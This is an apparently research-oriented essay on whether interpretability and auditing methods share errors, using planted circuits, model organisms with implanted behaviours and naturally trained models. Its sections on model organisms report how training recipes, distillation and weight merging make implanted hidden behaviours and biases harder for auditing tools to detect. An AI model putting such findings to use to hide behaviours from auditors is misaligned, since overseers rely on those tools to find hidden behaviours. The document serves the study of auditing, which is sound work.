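Suppose two methods use the same prompts, which never exercise 20 of 100 planted edges. Both methods miss those 20, and each independently misses a quarter of the other 80. Each method misses 40 edges, and they share about 25 misses, compared with 16 expected by chance, so phi is 0.38. If one method then gets prompts that fail to exercise a different random 20 edges, each method still misses 40, but they share only about 16. The methods' average scores don't change, so the effect of sharing prompts shows up only in the number of shared misses.

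The new prompts need to be a different kind, because more prompts from the same template would probably leave the same edges unexercised. Scores can also vary between samples from the same task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes an entry that recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled data. Some edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others, and the entrants filtered these edges out.

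The choice of replacement activations can matter even more. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC and tested it on two compiled programs, the fraction program and one that reverses a list. ACDC did badly on both when it replaced activations with those from other prompts, but when it replaced them with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any tolerance above zero. Both programs depend on positions, which probably explains the difference. If so, any method that compares prompts of the same length would tend to miss the same edges.

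Replacing activations with zeros is not a safe default, though. Conmy and colleagues ran their methods on networks whose weights they had reset. With zeros, subnetwork probing and a method that prunes attention heads could still find high-scoring circuits in these networks, which suggests that the two methods may sometimes report circuits that don't exist. A reset network is therefore a useful control for shared false positives, since any edges that two methods both report there can't come from a trained mechanism.

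The output measure is the easiest of a method's inputs to change. Some attention heads in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit lower the score of the correct name. If the helpful heads add 5 to the gap between the right and wrong names and one of these negative heads subtracts 2, the gap is 3, and removing the negative head raises it to 5. A method that keeps only the parts whose removal lowers the gap will discard this head, although the head is part of the mechanism. A measure of the distance from the full model's output would show a change of 2.

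Conmy and colleagues argue that all the methods they tested systematically miss components that partly cancel others, because the methods optimise a single metric. When they optimised the gap between the two names' scores, none of their name-completion runs recovered the negative heads. When they instead optimised KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, the negative heads appeared only at very small thresholds. To test this explanation, a researcher could plant a component that partly cancels another and run every method with both metrics. If the methods find the component only with KL divergence, they missed it because of the metric they shared.

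### Separating a shared assumption from a hard case

When two methods miss the same edge on every set of prompts, they may share an assumption, or the edge may be hard to find. Researchers can test a suspected assumption by planting a violation of it and varying the violation's strength. They can do this with the earlier example, in which two edges carry x and y into a capped sum, because raising the cap gradually removes the redundancy. Without a cap, the sum is 2 on the clean prompt. The table shows the magnitude of each method's score for each edge.

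| Cap on x + y | Patching one edge | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 (never reached) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a cap of 1, patching and EAP both miss the two edges. Patching works only if an important edge matters on its own, and it finds the edges as soon as the cap rises. EAP is accurate only if the slope at the clean prompt describes the whole change, and it fails until the network no longer reaches the cap. Testing a series of caps reveals this difference, which a joint error at one cap would not. Only EAP's errors would disappear if researchers replaced its estimates with exact patching.

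To test whether methods fail together because a case is hard, a researcher can change the suspected difficulty and check whether unrelated methods improve together. For instance, Gupta and colleagues' later training procedure for InterpBench replaces several spare nodes at once, which discourages backups. Training networks on the same program with the original and later procedures, using several random seeds for each, would give matched networks that differ mainly in how common backups are. If patching, EAP and CircuitLasso all find an edge more often when backups are rarer, the backups made the case hard. If CircuitLasso finds the edge even in the original networks, where patching and EAP miss it, the error comes from something that patching and EAP have in common.

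A joint error may also have more than one cause. Researchers could correct the answer key, vary the inputs and then alter the network, calculating phi after each step to see how much of the correlation between the methods' errors remains.

Most circuit-discovery research assumes that a task has one privileged circuit. This assumption is harder to test than others because the answer key often contains it too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ACDC, EAP and edge pruning, which learns which edges to remove, can each return several good circuits for the same task with little overlap between them. Running each method repeatedly on a planted network with two complete pathways would show whether it sometimes finds one and sometimes the other.

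### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Methods can also go wrong together because researchers use the same score to choose among their outputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* measured how often this happens on 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench and four that people had analysed by hand in pretrained language models. It ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and subnetwork probing on edges 30 times each per task, with different prompts each time, producing 1,680 circuits. Each circuit was the same size as the task's reference circuit.

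The study then compared pairs of distinct circuits that the same method had found for the same task. A pair was misranked if, on new prompts, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched fewer of the full model's answers or, for one task, gave fewer correct answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs that KL divergence misranked for each way of replacing the activations outside the circuit.

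| Method | Hand-analysed: other prompts | Hand-analysed: averages | Hand-analysed: zeros | InterpBench: other prompts | InterpBench: averages | InterpBench: zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 |
| Subnetwork probing | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 |

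Choosing at random would misrank half of the pairs that differ, so faithfulness with zeros was useless for choosing between ACDC's InterpBench circuits. With activations from other prompts instead of zeros, choosing the wrong circuit lost less than two percentage points on average for every method. The study also made random edits to the reference circuits without running any discovery method and found misranked pairs in all 14 tasks, so the scoring alone can produce the error.

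The study repeated the comparison with two other scores, the logit difference and the probability difference, which measure the gap between right and wrong answers in different units. It also counted how often the three scores misranked the same pair, which is enough to build a joint-error table. The percentages, expected counts and phi values below are calculated from those counts, excluding pairs that did equally well on new prompts.

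| | Hand-analysed tasks | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 13,482 | 28,137 |
| KL divergence wrong | 34% | 27% |
| Logit difference wrong | 32% | 38% |
| Probability difference wrong | 35% | 24% |
| All three wrong | 1,354 | 3,019 |
| All three wrong, if independent | 515 | 691 |
| Phi, KL and logit difference | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Phi, KL and probability difference | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Phi, logit and probability difference | 0.33 | 0.17 |

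The three scores were all wrong together 2.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent on the hand-analysed tasks, and 4.4 times as often on InterpBench. Agreement between KL divergence and the probability difference is weak confirmation on InterpBench, where they mostly make the same mistakes, but it is more informative on the hand-analysed tasks. These figures pool all three kinds of replacement, so the correlation may be partly because some replacements are harder for every score. The same circuit also appears in many pairs, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of pairs.

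All three scores come from the same runs of the same circuits, with the same replacement activations. A test of whether those activations cause misranking used 100 misranked pairs of circuits. It kept the circuits fixed and restored the model's original activations on some connections outside them. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking by KL divergence, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

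This is good evidence that replacement activations contribute to the problem. But the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and the study ran no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs. If restorations reversed those rankings just as often, the result would mainly show that the rankings are unstable.

On all ten InterpBench networks, EAP-IG's circuits matched the full model's answers at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did. In case 113, EAP-IG returned 30 different circuits that all matched the model perfectly, and at most one of them can be the planted circuit. Two methods could therefore both return circuits that closely match the model's answers and still make the same mistakes about its mechanism.

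### Using averages to test for shared errors

Another test is to measure how much averaging the methods improves results, since averaging doesn't remove errors they share. The circuit track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, which had eight methods from three teams, provides some evidence.

The task used two scores. For a circuit C, let m(C) be the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, m(N) the gap for the full model, and m(∅) the gap when every activation comes from the other prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is:

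f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

Mondorf and colleagues submitted three combinations of methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. The parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. The sequential ensemble starts edge pruning from EAP-IG scores. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores. The table compares these combinations with single methods on name completion in GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and on multiple-choice questions in Qwen.

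| Method | CPR, GPT-2 names | CPR, Qwen names | CPR, Qwen multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 1.45 | not reported |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
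| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

(The figures for EAP, EAP-IG on activations and exact patching come from the shared task's own table, which seems to give public test scores for its baselines. The others are private test scores.)

On name completion, the parallel ensemble beat all three of its members in both models, even though EAP did very badly on Qwen. The three methods' errors can't be identical on that task. On multiple choice, the parallel ensemble scored only slightly higher than its weakest member, but that test had just 50 questions. Its average CPR over the three tasks was no better than that of EAP-IG on inputs alone.

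These gains can't be converted into an error correlation, because CPR does not count wrong edges. In the earlier example, a circuit without the negative head has a gap of 5, while the full model has a gap of 3. If the gap is zero when every activation comes from the other prompt, f is 1.67 for the incomplete circuit and 1 for the complete one. An ensemble could therefore raise its CPR by leaving out more of the components that lower the score. CMD penalises this overshoot, and the hybrid's CMD only equalled that of EAP-IG on inputs.

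Better estimates of patching effects can't fully explain the gains either. On Qwen's name completion, the parallel ensemble scored 1.88, compared with 1.21 for the exact patching that its members approximate. If the ensemble had only cancelled out its members' errors, its score should have moved towards the score for exact patching, not past it.

The fourth method in the hybrid is not independent of the others, because it starts from EAP-IG's scores and, on both Qwen tasks, also takes from EAP-IG the sign that indicates whether each edge helps or hurts. Mondorf and colleagues chose the method's settings by minimising CMD minus CPR on validation data, so some of its gain may come from tuning for the measures that the leaderboard uses. They also tried information flow routes, a different approach to scoring edges, but left it out because its results were clearly weaker, though a weaker method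 can still improve a hybrid if its errors differ enough.

The paper compared several ways of combining scores, and the mean worked best. Taking the minimum, which favours edges that every method scores highly, is the closest equivalent to trusting only what the methods agree on. It did worse than the mean, which is a reason to be wary of using agreement as a filter, but the paper doesn't report the size of the difference.

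None of the ensembles has a score on InterpBench, so the results don't show whether averaging recovers more planted edges. Scores on language models are a poor guide to how well a method recovers them. EAP-IG on inputs had the best average CPR of the single methods above, but it scored 0.71 on InterpBench, below EAP at 0.73 and EAP-IG on activations at 0.81. A random ranking scored 0.44.

A planted network small enough for exact patching would allow a direct calculation. Suppose that n methods estimate the effect of patching each edge, with errors of similar variance V, and that the errors of their average have variance V̄. Rearranging the formula for the variance of an average gives the correlation between their errors:

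ρ = (nV̄/V − 1) / (n − 1)

If averaging three methods reduces the variance by only a fifth, V̄/V is 0.8 and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.7. This correlation covers only errors in estimating the patching effect. Missing an edge that exact patching also misses would not count as an error, so researchers still need the joint-miss table for the planted edges.

Two further comparisons would show where any gain comes from. The first averages EAP-IG's scores over three samples of prompts. If this helps as much as averaging three EAP variants, the variants contribute little beyond reducing noise. The second puts CircuitLasso's scores on the same scale as EAP-IG's and adds the two. If adding CircuitLasso improves the ranking of planted edges more than adding another EAP variant of similar accuracy, its errors overlap less with EAP-IG's than the variant's do.

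## Whether the results hold for naturally trained models

When two methods make the same error on a planted network, researchers can test the cause because they can rebuild the network and know what should change. But most people who cite agreement between two methods are studying a language model without planted mechanisms. Ideally, each method's error rate, the ranking of the methods, and the correlation between their errors would carry over from planted networks to these models.

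Any of these can carry over without the others. In the running example, A misses 30 of 100 planted edges, B misses 40, and 24 of the edges are missed by both, which gives a phi of 0.53. If both methods miss twice as many on a natural model with 100 real edges, 60 and 80, A is still the better method, but the two could share anywhere from 40 to 60 misses, so phi could be anything from −0.41 to 0.61. Published work has compared rankings and success rates across different kinds of model, but the evidence on correlations is only indirect.

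### Rankings of circuit methods

*MIB* scores the same methods on a planted network and on natural ones, so the rankings can be compared directly. The planted network is a single transformer, built in the style of InterpBench, that implements a known circuit for name completion. *MIB* scores methods on it by AUROC over edges. The natural networks are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, tested on 11 model-task pairs. Nobody knows the right edges for these, so the score is the circuit-model distance (CMD) from the previous section, where lower is better.

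Seven methods ran on all 11 pairs. The last column is an average calculated from the paper's table.

| Method | AUROC, planted network | Average CMD, 11 natural pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| EAP, replacing from other prompts | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Node attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.62 | 0.32 |
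| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The information flow routes method links two components when the output of one resembles the input of the other, and it does not intervene on the network. Node attribution patching scores whole components and includes all the outgoing edges of each component it keeps.

Leaving out the random ranking, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.47, below the roughly 0.79 needed for statistical significance with seven methods. Most of the agreement comes from the two node methods, which do badly in both columns. Among the four edge attribution methods at the top, the order is nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Information flow routes and EAP-IG on inputs tie on the planted network, but on natural models EAP-IG on inputs has the best average and information flow routes is not far ahead of a random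 ranking.

Ten methods were tested on name completion, the planted network's task, in GPT-2 and Qwen. The table below compares their rankings with and without exact edge patching, which *MIB* ran on fewer examples because that method is slow.

| Rankings compared | Ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Planted network and GPT-2 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Planted network and Qwen | 0.65 | 0.58 |
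| GPT-2 and Qwen | 0.47 | 0.89 |

If exact patching is left out, the methods rank in almost the same order on the two naturally trained models, GPT-2 and Qwen. The order on the planted network is much less similar to either. Exact patching scored 0.28 on the planted network, worse than a random ranking, and 0.02 on GPT-2, the best of any method. On Qwen it scored 0.49, one of the worst results. *MIB* suggests that the small number of examples may explain the Qwen score, or that testing each edge separately may not predict well what happens when many are removed at once.

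The mismatch may come from the different scores as well as the different networks. AUROC measures how well a method finds the planted edges, while CMD measures how closely a circuit matches the model's behaviour, and the previous section showed that a worse circuit can match behaviour better. Calculating CMD on the planted network would separate the two explanations. If the methods' CMD ranking there matched their ranking on GPT-2 and Qwen, the planted network would be a fair stand-in, and the choice of score would explain the difference.

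Results can also differ between natural models. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a method that scores whole paths through the network instead of edges had a CMD on name completion of 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen. A ranking of methods from one natural model may therefore not hold for another.

### InterpBench's own test of realism

Gupta and colleagues tested whether ACDC, a circuit-finding method, behaves similarly on their semi-synthetic networks and on ordinary ones. For 11 randomly chosen tasks, they compared a compiled transformer, a semi-synthetic one, and one trained in the usual way on the same inputs and outputs. They ran ACDC on each at a series of thresholds, replaced every node that ACDC rejected with its average activation, and measured the remaining accuracy. The ordinary networks' accuracy correlated more closely with that of the semi-synthetic networks than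 with that of the compiled ones.

They also plotted the weights of one layer for the fraction program. The weights had nearly the same distribution in the semi-synthetic network as in the ordinary network, but a different one in the compiled network.

This is good evidence that InterpBench is more realistic than compiled transformers, as the test was designed to show, but weaker evidence that errors carry over to ordinary networks. The test used one method, so it can't show whether two methods make mistakes on the same kinds of edges in both networks. It also measured accuracy after removal, because the ordinary network's true mechanism isn't known. The ordinary networks were tiny transformers that perform one task, and Gupta and colleagues warn that results on InterpBench may not represent larger models, which carry out many tasks at once.

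A small extension would provide some evidence about how correlated the methods' errors are. A researcher could run ACDC and EAP on the semi-synthetic and ordinary networks for the same task and compare how many nodes both methods keep. Unlike counting joint errors, this doesn't require knowing the true mechanism. If the two methods agree far more often on one network than on the other, then their error rates, their error correlation, or the number of nodes the network uses must differ between the two.

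### The model organism lottery

For language models with implanted behaviours, the equivalent question is whether the training recipe affects how easily a tool finds the behaviour. AuditBench's results differed greatly between its four recipes, but its models also differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this difference in strength in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

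They implanted three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes when the topic is food, and mentioning submarines when the topic is military. They used seven training recipes for each behaviour. Six fine-tune a finished model using demonstration transcripts, synthetic documents, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and pushes the model towards the preferred one. Each of these three methods has one version with only relevant data and one where half the data is unrelated.

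The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, is meant to resemble how a behaviour might arise in ordinary training. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, has a fully public training history, so the researchers could rerun its original DPO stage after changing some of the data to favour the behaviour. They repeated the recipes on Gemma-3-1b-it, another small model, and trained some extra variants, for a total of 61 models.

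The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all the variants of a behaviour showed it about equally often when triggered. On test prompts, nearly all the variants had rates within six percentage points of the integrated DPO version's. On other prompts, the models showed the behaviour 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also gave ordinary replies from the models to a language model that hadn't been told the behaviour, and it rarely guessed it. They dropped the submarine models trained on synthetic documents from the main comparison because the language model often guessed their behaviour.

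They then tried four tools, mostly on the difference between the trained model's activations and the original model's:

- activation oracles
- steering with the average activation difference
- the logit lens
- the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for the way representations change between layers

They left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because these gave little valid signal.

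Integrated DPO produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in essentially every behaviour and both architectures. The logit lens was an exception on the Italian food models. Otherwise, the ranking of recipes changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing only how the researchers generated the training data also changed the scores. Shuffling the data hardly changed them, but the researchers tested that only on the cake models, on which most tools did poorly.

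Distillation had the largest effect. The researchers trained 96 more models, called students, on replies written by an organism of the other architecture. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models of the same architecture. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students of DPO-trained organisms. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student learns the behaviour from fairly ordinary replies, and so doesn't pick up stylistic oddities in the original training data.

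These models have about a billion parameters and trivial behaviours, and according to the study, larger models with more serious behaviours need testing. But the central finding, that a tool's success on an organism depends heavily on how the organism was made, is hard to dismiss because the study controlled for the most obvious alternative explanation.

### How a recipe creates or hides error correlation

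Suppose tools A and B each find the behaviour in 80% of models from one recipe and 20% of models from another, and that their errors are independent within each recipe. On a collection with equal numbers of both, each tool misses the behaviour in half of the models. In 34% of the models both tools miss it, compared with 25% expected by chance, so phi is 0.36. A benchmark built from either recipe alone would give a phi of zero.

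Now suppose B's strengths are reversed, so it finds 20% with the first recipe and 80% with the second. Both tools then miss only 16%, and phi is −0.36. The tools look complementary, but this helps an auditor only if natural behaviours vary in the same way as the two recipes.

A recipe can also hide a correlation between the tools' mistakes by producing models that are too easy to interpret. If both tools succeed on 95% of the models, a collection of 20 contains about one miss for each tool, which is too few to show whether the misses tend to coincide.

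The lottery study's figures give a sense of how large these effects might be. If two tools each succeeded on 41.1% of directly trained models and 16.3% of students, and nothing else linked their errors, phi over an equal mixture would be only 0.08. But the gap between the two kinds of model was as large as 55 points in some comparisons. If both tools succeeded on 60% of directly trained models and 5% of students, phi would be 0.34.

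Activation oracles and steering both did badly on the integrated DPO models, so their misses probably overlap more on models trained this way than ordinary model organisms would suggest. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens are related more simply, since they are the same calculation at the last layer.

### Readable traces and damaged models

Two side effects of fine-tuning may explain part of the variation. Minder and colleagues reported the first in 2025, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Training a model intensively on one narrow subject leaves traces of that subject in its activations, even on unrelated text. Adding the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations to the model during generation often revealed the training subject.

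Such a trace can make tools succeed together for the wrong reason. Two tools that read activation differences could both pick up the word "submarine" from the trace without detecting the condition that triggers the behaviour. Their results would agree on every organism with a trace, and both tools would fail on a natural model without one. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in a little unrelated data reliably reduced the traces. Szablewski and colleagues found mixing less reliable, even with much more unrelated data.

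The second side effect of planting a mechanism is damage to the model's other behavior. Wang and colleagues studied 80 Pando models, which follow planted decision trees and had been fine-tuned to answer with a single word. The released models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, and 46.7% on a measure of whether a judge could tell their written reasoning from the original's. Retraining each model on the same rule with DPO improved both significantly.

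They then ran nine interpretability tools on the old and new versions. The logit lens's accuracy improved more on models whose general abilities had recovered more, and the validation scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that improvement. The logit lens had performed at baseline level in the original Pando experiments, and damage to the models may partly explain that failure. If the damage also contributed to other tools' failures, the tools would fail together less often on an undamaged model than the original experiments suggest.

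In their own clinical models, the same property affects two different kinds of tool. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to have biases about patients' race, gender or age, and audited 163 versions that showed their bias adequately. Among the race models, the Jacobian lens and the models' written reasoning both revealed more about the bias in models that kept more medical knowledge (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.34). If medical knowledge were the only link between the two tools, we would expect a correlation of roughly 0.17 between how much each reveals, the product of those figures.

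Among the gender models, by contrast, the Jacobian lens recovered less from those with better chat quality (correlation −0.40). More realistic organisms can therefore make tools look better or worse, depending on the behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that these are all correlations, and that they did not show that the validation scores cause the differences.

They also propose a way to reduce the damage, which is to average the organism's weights with the original model's:

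merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism weights

In their example, a model with a q of 0.8 still showed its bias as often as the unmerged one, and the behaviour fell below their threshold only at 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning rose steadily as q fell. Researchers could test whether an error correlation depends on damage from fine-tuning by calculating phi for the same set of organisms at a q of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. If phi falls as q falls, the correlation comes partly from the fine-tuning. But this range of q is narrow, and a merged model with a q of 0.8 is still an organism rather than a naturally trained model.

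### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Instead of planting a mechanism, researchers can find the correct answer by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts. An automated investigator edited each prompt in five to 15 ways and measured how the rate of the behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30.

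They used such experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed the rate by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in plain words.

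For both target models, the predictor did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with two other language models as the predictor, and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier auditing games to what the tools look for. An implanted behaviour produces something odd in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can search for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so the auditor needs to find out which part of the prompt mattered. The tools usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

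This is a plausible shared weakness of tools that read activations, and it would not show up on most model organisms. But the average scores can't establish that the tools fail on the same claims. Their output improved some of the predictor's answers and worsened others, and the gains and losses cancelled. The tests also excluded steering and activation patching, since an agent that can intervene could nearly run the experiment itself, so the result is not evidence about errors shared by methods that intervene.

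Even so, the design provides a list of items with known answers, which natural models usually lack. The researchers released the data and code, so anyone could rerun the tools and make a table with one row per claim. The conversation-only predictor is the baseline, and as with AuditBench, the claims it gets right and those it gets wrong need separate tables. Up to four claims come from the same investigation, so a bootstrap should resample investigations.

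### Explaining a model's mistakes

*MIB* includes a model and task only if the model is right at least 75% of the time, so its tests on naturally trained models mostly cover correct behaviour. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits also reproduce a model's wrong answers. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 name-completion prompts. They ran four circuits on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right, replacing all activations outside each circuit with their averages. The table shows how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model.

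| Circuit | When GPT-2 is right | When GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

This task has only two possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the correct name. Circuits that miss the same error therefore agree with one another and disagree with the model. The paper doesn't count how often this happens, but its percentages imply that the hand-derived, ACDC and edge pruning circuits must have missed at least 62% of GPT-2's errors in common, and all four circuits at least 20%. If their misses were independent, we would expect all four to miss the same error about 39% of the time.

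These minimums hold whatever the correlation is. When every method misses most of the items, the methods must miss many of the same items even if their errors are unrelated, so a phi near zero would not be reassuring.

Zhang and colleagues improved the hand-derived circuit's poor performance by searching for attention heads it was missing and adding 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors. Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. When they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack", 107 of the 137 recovered errors disappeared.

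The published key for GPT-2 omits both the added heads and the first MLP layer, so these components would count as shared false positives for any methods that correctly reported them.

The failure is common but not universal, and results on other tasks are more mixed. On multiple-choice science questions, part of the gap between correct answers and errors arises because models make more errors on close calls, where a small change in the network can change the answer. At one circuit size, Llama-3.1 8B's circuit matched 80% of all correct answers, 55% of the errors, and 47% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. On a task of completing Python documentation, EAP-IG's circuit matched errors slightly more often than correct answers.

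### When several circuits are right

Error is harder to define for the components of a natural model. In the table above, ACDC's circuit has 402 edges and EAP-IG's has 6,498, yet both reproduce more than 97% of the model's correct answers. Even if EAP-IG's circuit contains all of ACDC's edges, those edges make up only 6% of it.

*CircuitKIT*, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, described earlier, also show that different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.

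An error correlation is almost meaningless on a single network with redundant pathways. Suppose a model has two complete pathways of ten edges each, and two methods each return one pathway at random. Scored against all 20 edges, each method misses ten. If they choose the same pathway, they miss the same ten edges and phi is 1. If they choose different pathways, they have no misses in common and phi is −1. Phi averages zero over many networks, but someone studying one language model would see one of these extreme values even though neither method had made a mistake.

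If both methods instead tend to select the same pathway, perhaps because it is shorter or has larger activations, phi would be high on every network. This would be a real dependence between the methods, and their agreement would not show that the other pathway is unimportant.

On natural models, it is better to define an error as a wrong prediction about an experiment. For example, a proposed circuit may predict that removing a certain head will change the answer on certain prompts. Two circuits with no edges in common can both be right or both be wrong about this. Karvonen and colleagues' claims and Zhang and colleagues' wrong answers are of this kind. The experiments should differ from those used to find the circuits, since a method that searches by patching will usually predict the results of similar patches.

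### Whether planted networks set a lower bound

Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench is useful even though it is unrealistic. Its networks are small and have one task each, so if a method can't find the circuit there, it can't be trusted on a large model. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar case for their claims, which anyone could check by running the experiment. Tools matter most when claims can't be checked this way, but a tool that fails on the easy questions is unlikely to succeed on the hard ones. On this view, planted networks are useful mainly for finding methods that fail, since success on them proves little.

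The argument holds only if planted networks are easier than ordinary ones in every respect that matters, and there are reasons to doubt this. InterpBench's networks have very small gradients, which may handicap gradient methods more than ordinary networks would. Exact patching did worse than chance on *MIB*'s planted network but better than every other method on GPT-2. The logit lens improved as Wang and colleagues' retrained models became more like ordinary ones. In each case, researchers who applied the argument strictly would have discarded a method for a failure that the test network may have caused.

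The argument has a further gap when applied to error correlation. If natural models are harder, methods will miss more on them, and joint misses will rise because there is less room for misses not to overlap. For example, if two methods miss 60% and 70% of items, at least 30% of items are missed by both. But the correlation depends on whether the methods share more misses than chance predicts, and it can rise or fall as a task gets harder. The correlation measured on a planted network is therefore not a lower bound for natural models.

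Planted networks are still useful for refuting claims that two methods have separate weaknesses. One well-understood class of networks on which both methods fail for the same reason shows that such a claim is false in general. That shared cause might not arise in natural models. Whether it does depends on what the cause is, so the tests in the previous section matter more here than the value of phi. For example, EAP misses an edge when the output has reached a cap and its slope is zero. A researcher can look for that condition in a natural model without knowing any of the model's circuits.

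The opposite inference is much weaker, because two methods whose errors were independent on planted networks may still share a weakness that those networks never exposed. The three activation-reading tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study had all done well in earlier auditing games.

### Rules for carrying a correlation to a new model

- Carry over the cause, and check that it is present. If two methods failed together because of backup pathways, test pairs of components in the new model to see whether backups are common. If the cause was a shared set of prompts, the correlation will follow the prompts to any model.
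- Treat a strong correlation and a weak one differently. A strong one with a cause that applies to the new model is a good reason to count the two methods as one. A weak one is a reason to test further before claiming independence.
- For model organisms, measure phi separately for each recipe, with the strength of the behaviour matched, and report the range. Include distilled models and, where the training data is public, models with the behaviour built into an ordinary training stage. If only one recipe is available, say so next to the number.
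- Plant something in the model under study. A copy of it with an implanted behaviour, merged part of the way back towards the original, shares its architecture and most of its knowledge. This costs more than relying on a published benchmark, but *MIB*'s rankings differ enough between models to justify it.
- Compare agreement rates before relying on error rates. In the running example, A reports 120 edges, B reports 110 and they share 79. If they report as many on a similar natural network but share only 40, then something has changed, and the planted phi no longer applies.
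- Recalculate how many agreed items are real, using the number of candidates in the new model, because that share can fall sharply as the number of absent edges grows.
- Collect at least some natural items with known answers, such as prompt edits whose effects have been measured or the model's own mistakes. A few dozen would reveal only a strong correlation, but they come from the kind of model that the claim is about.
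- Until someone has done this, give the credibility of an agreed finding as a range. In the running example, an edge that A reports has a 58% chance of being real if B's agreement adds nothing, 68% with the correlation measured on planted networks, and 94% if the errors are independent.
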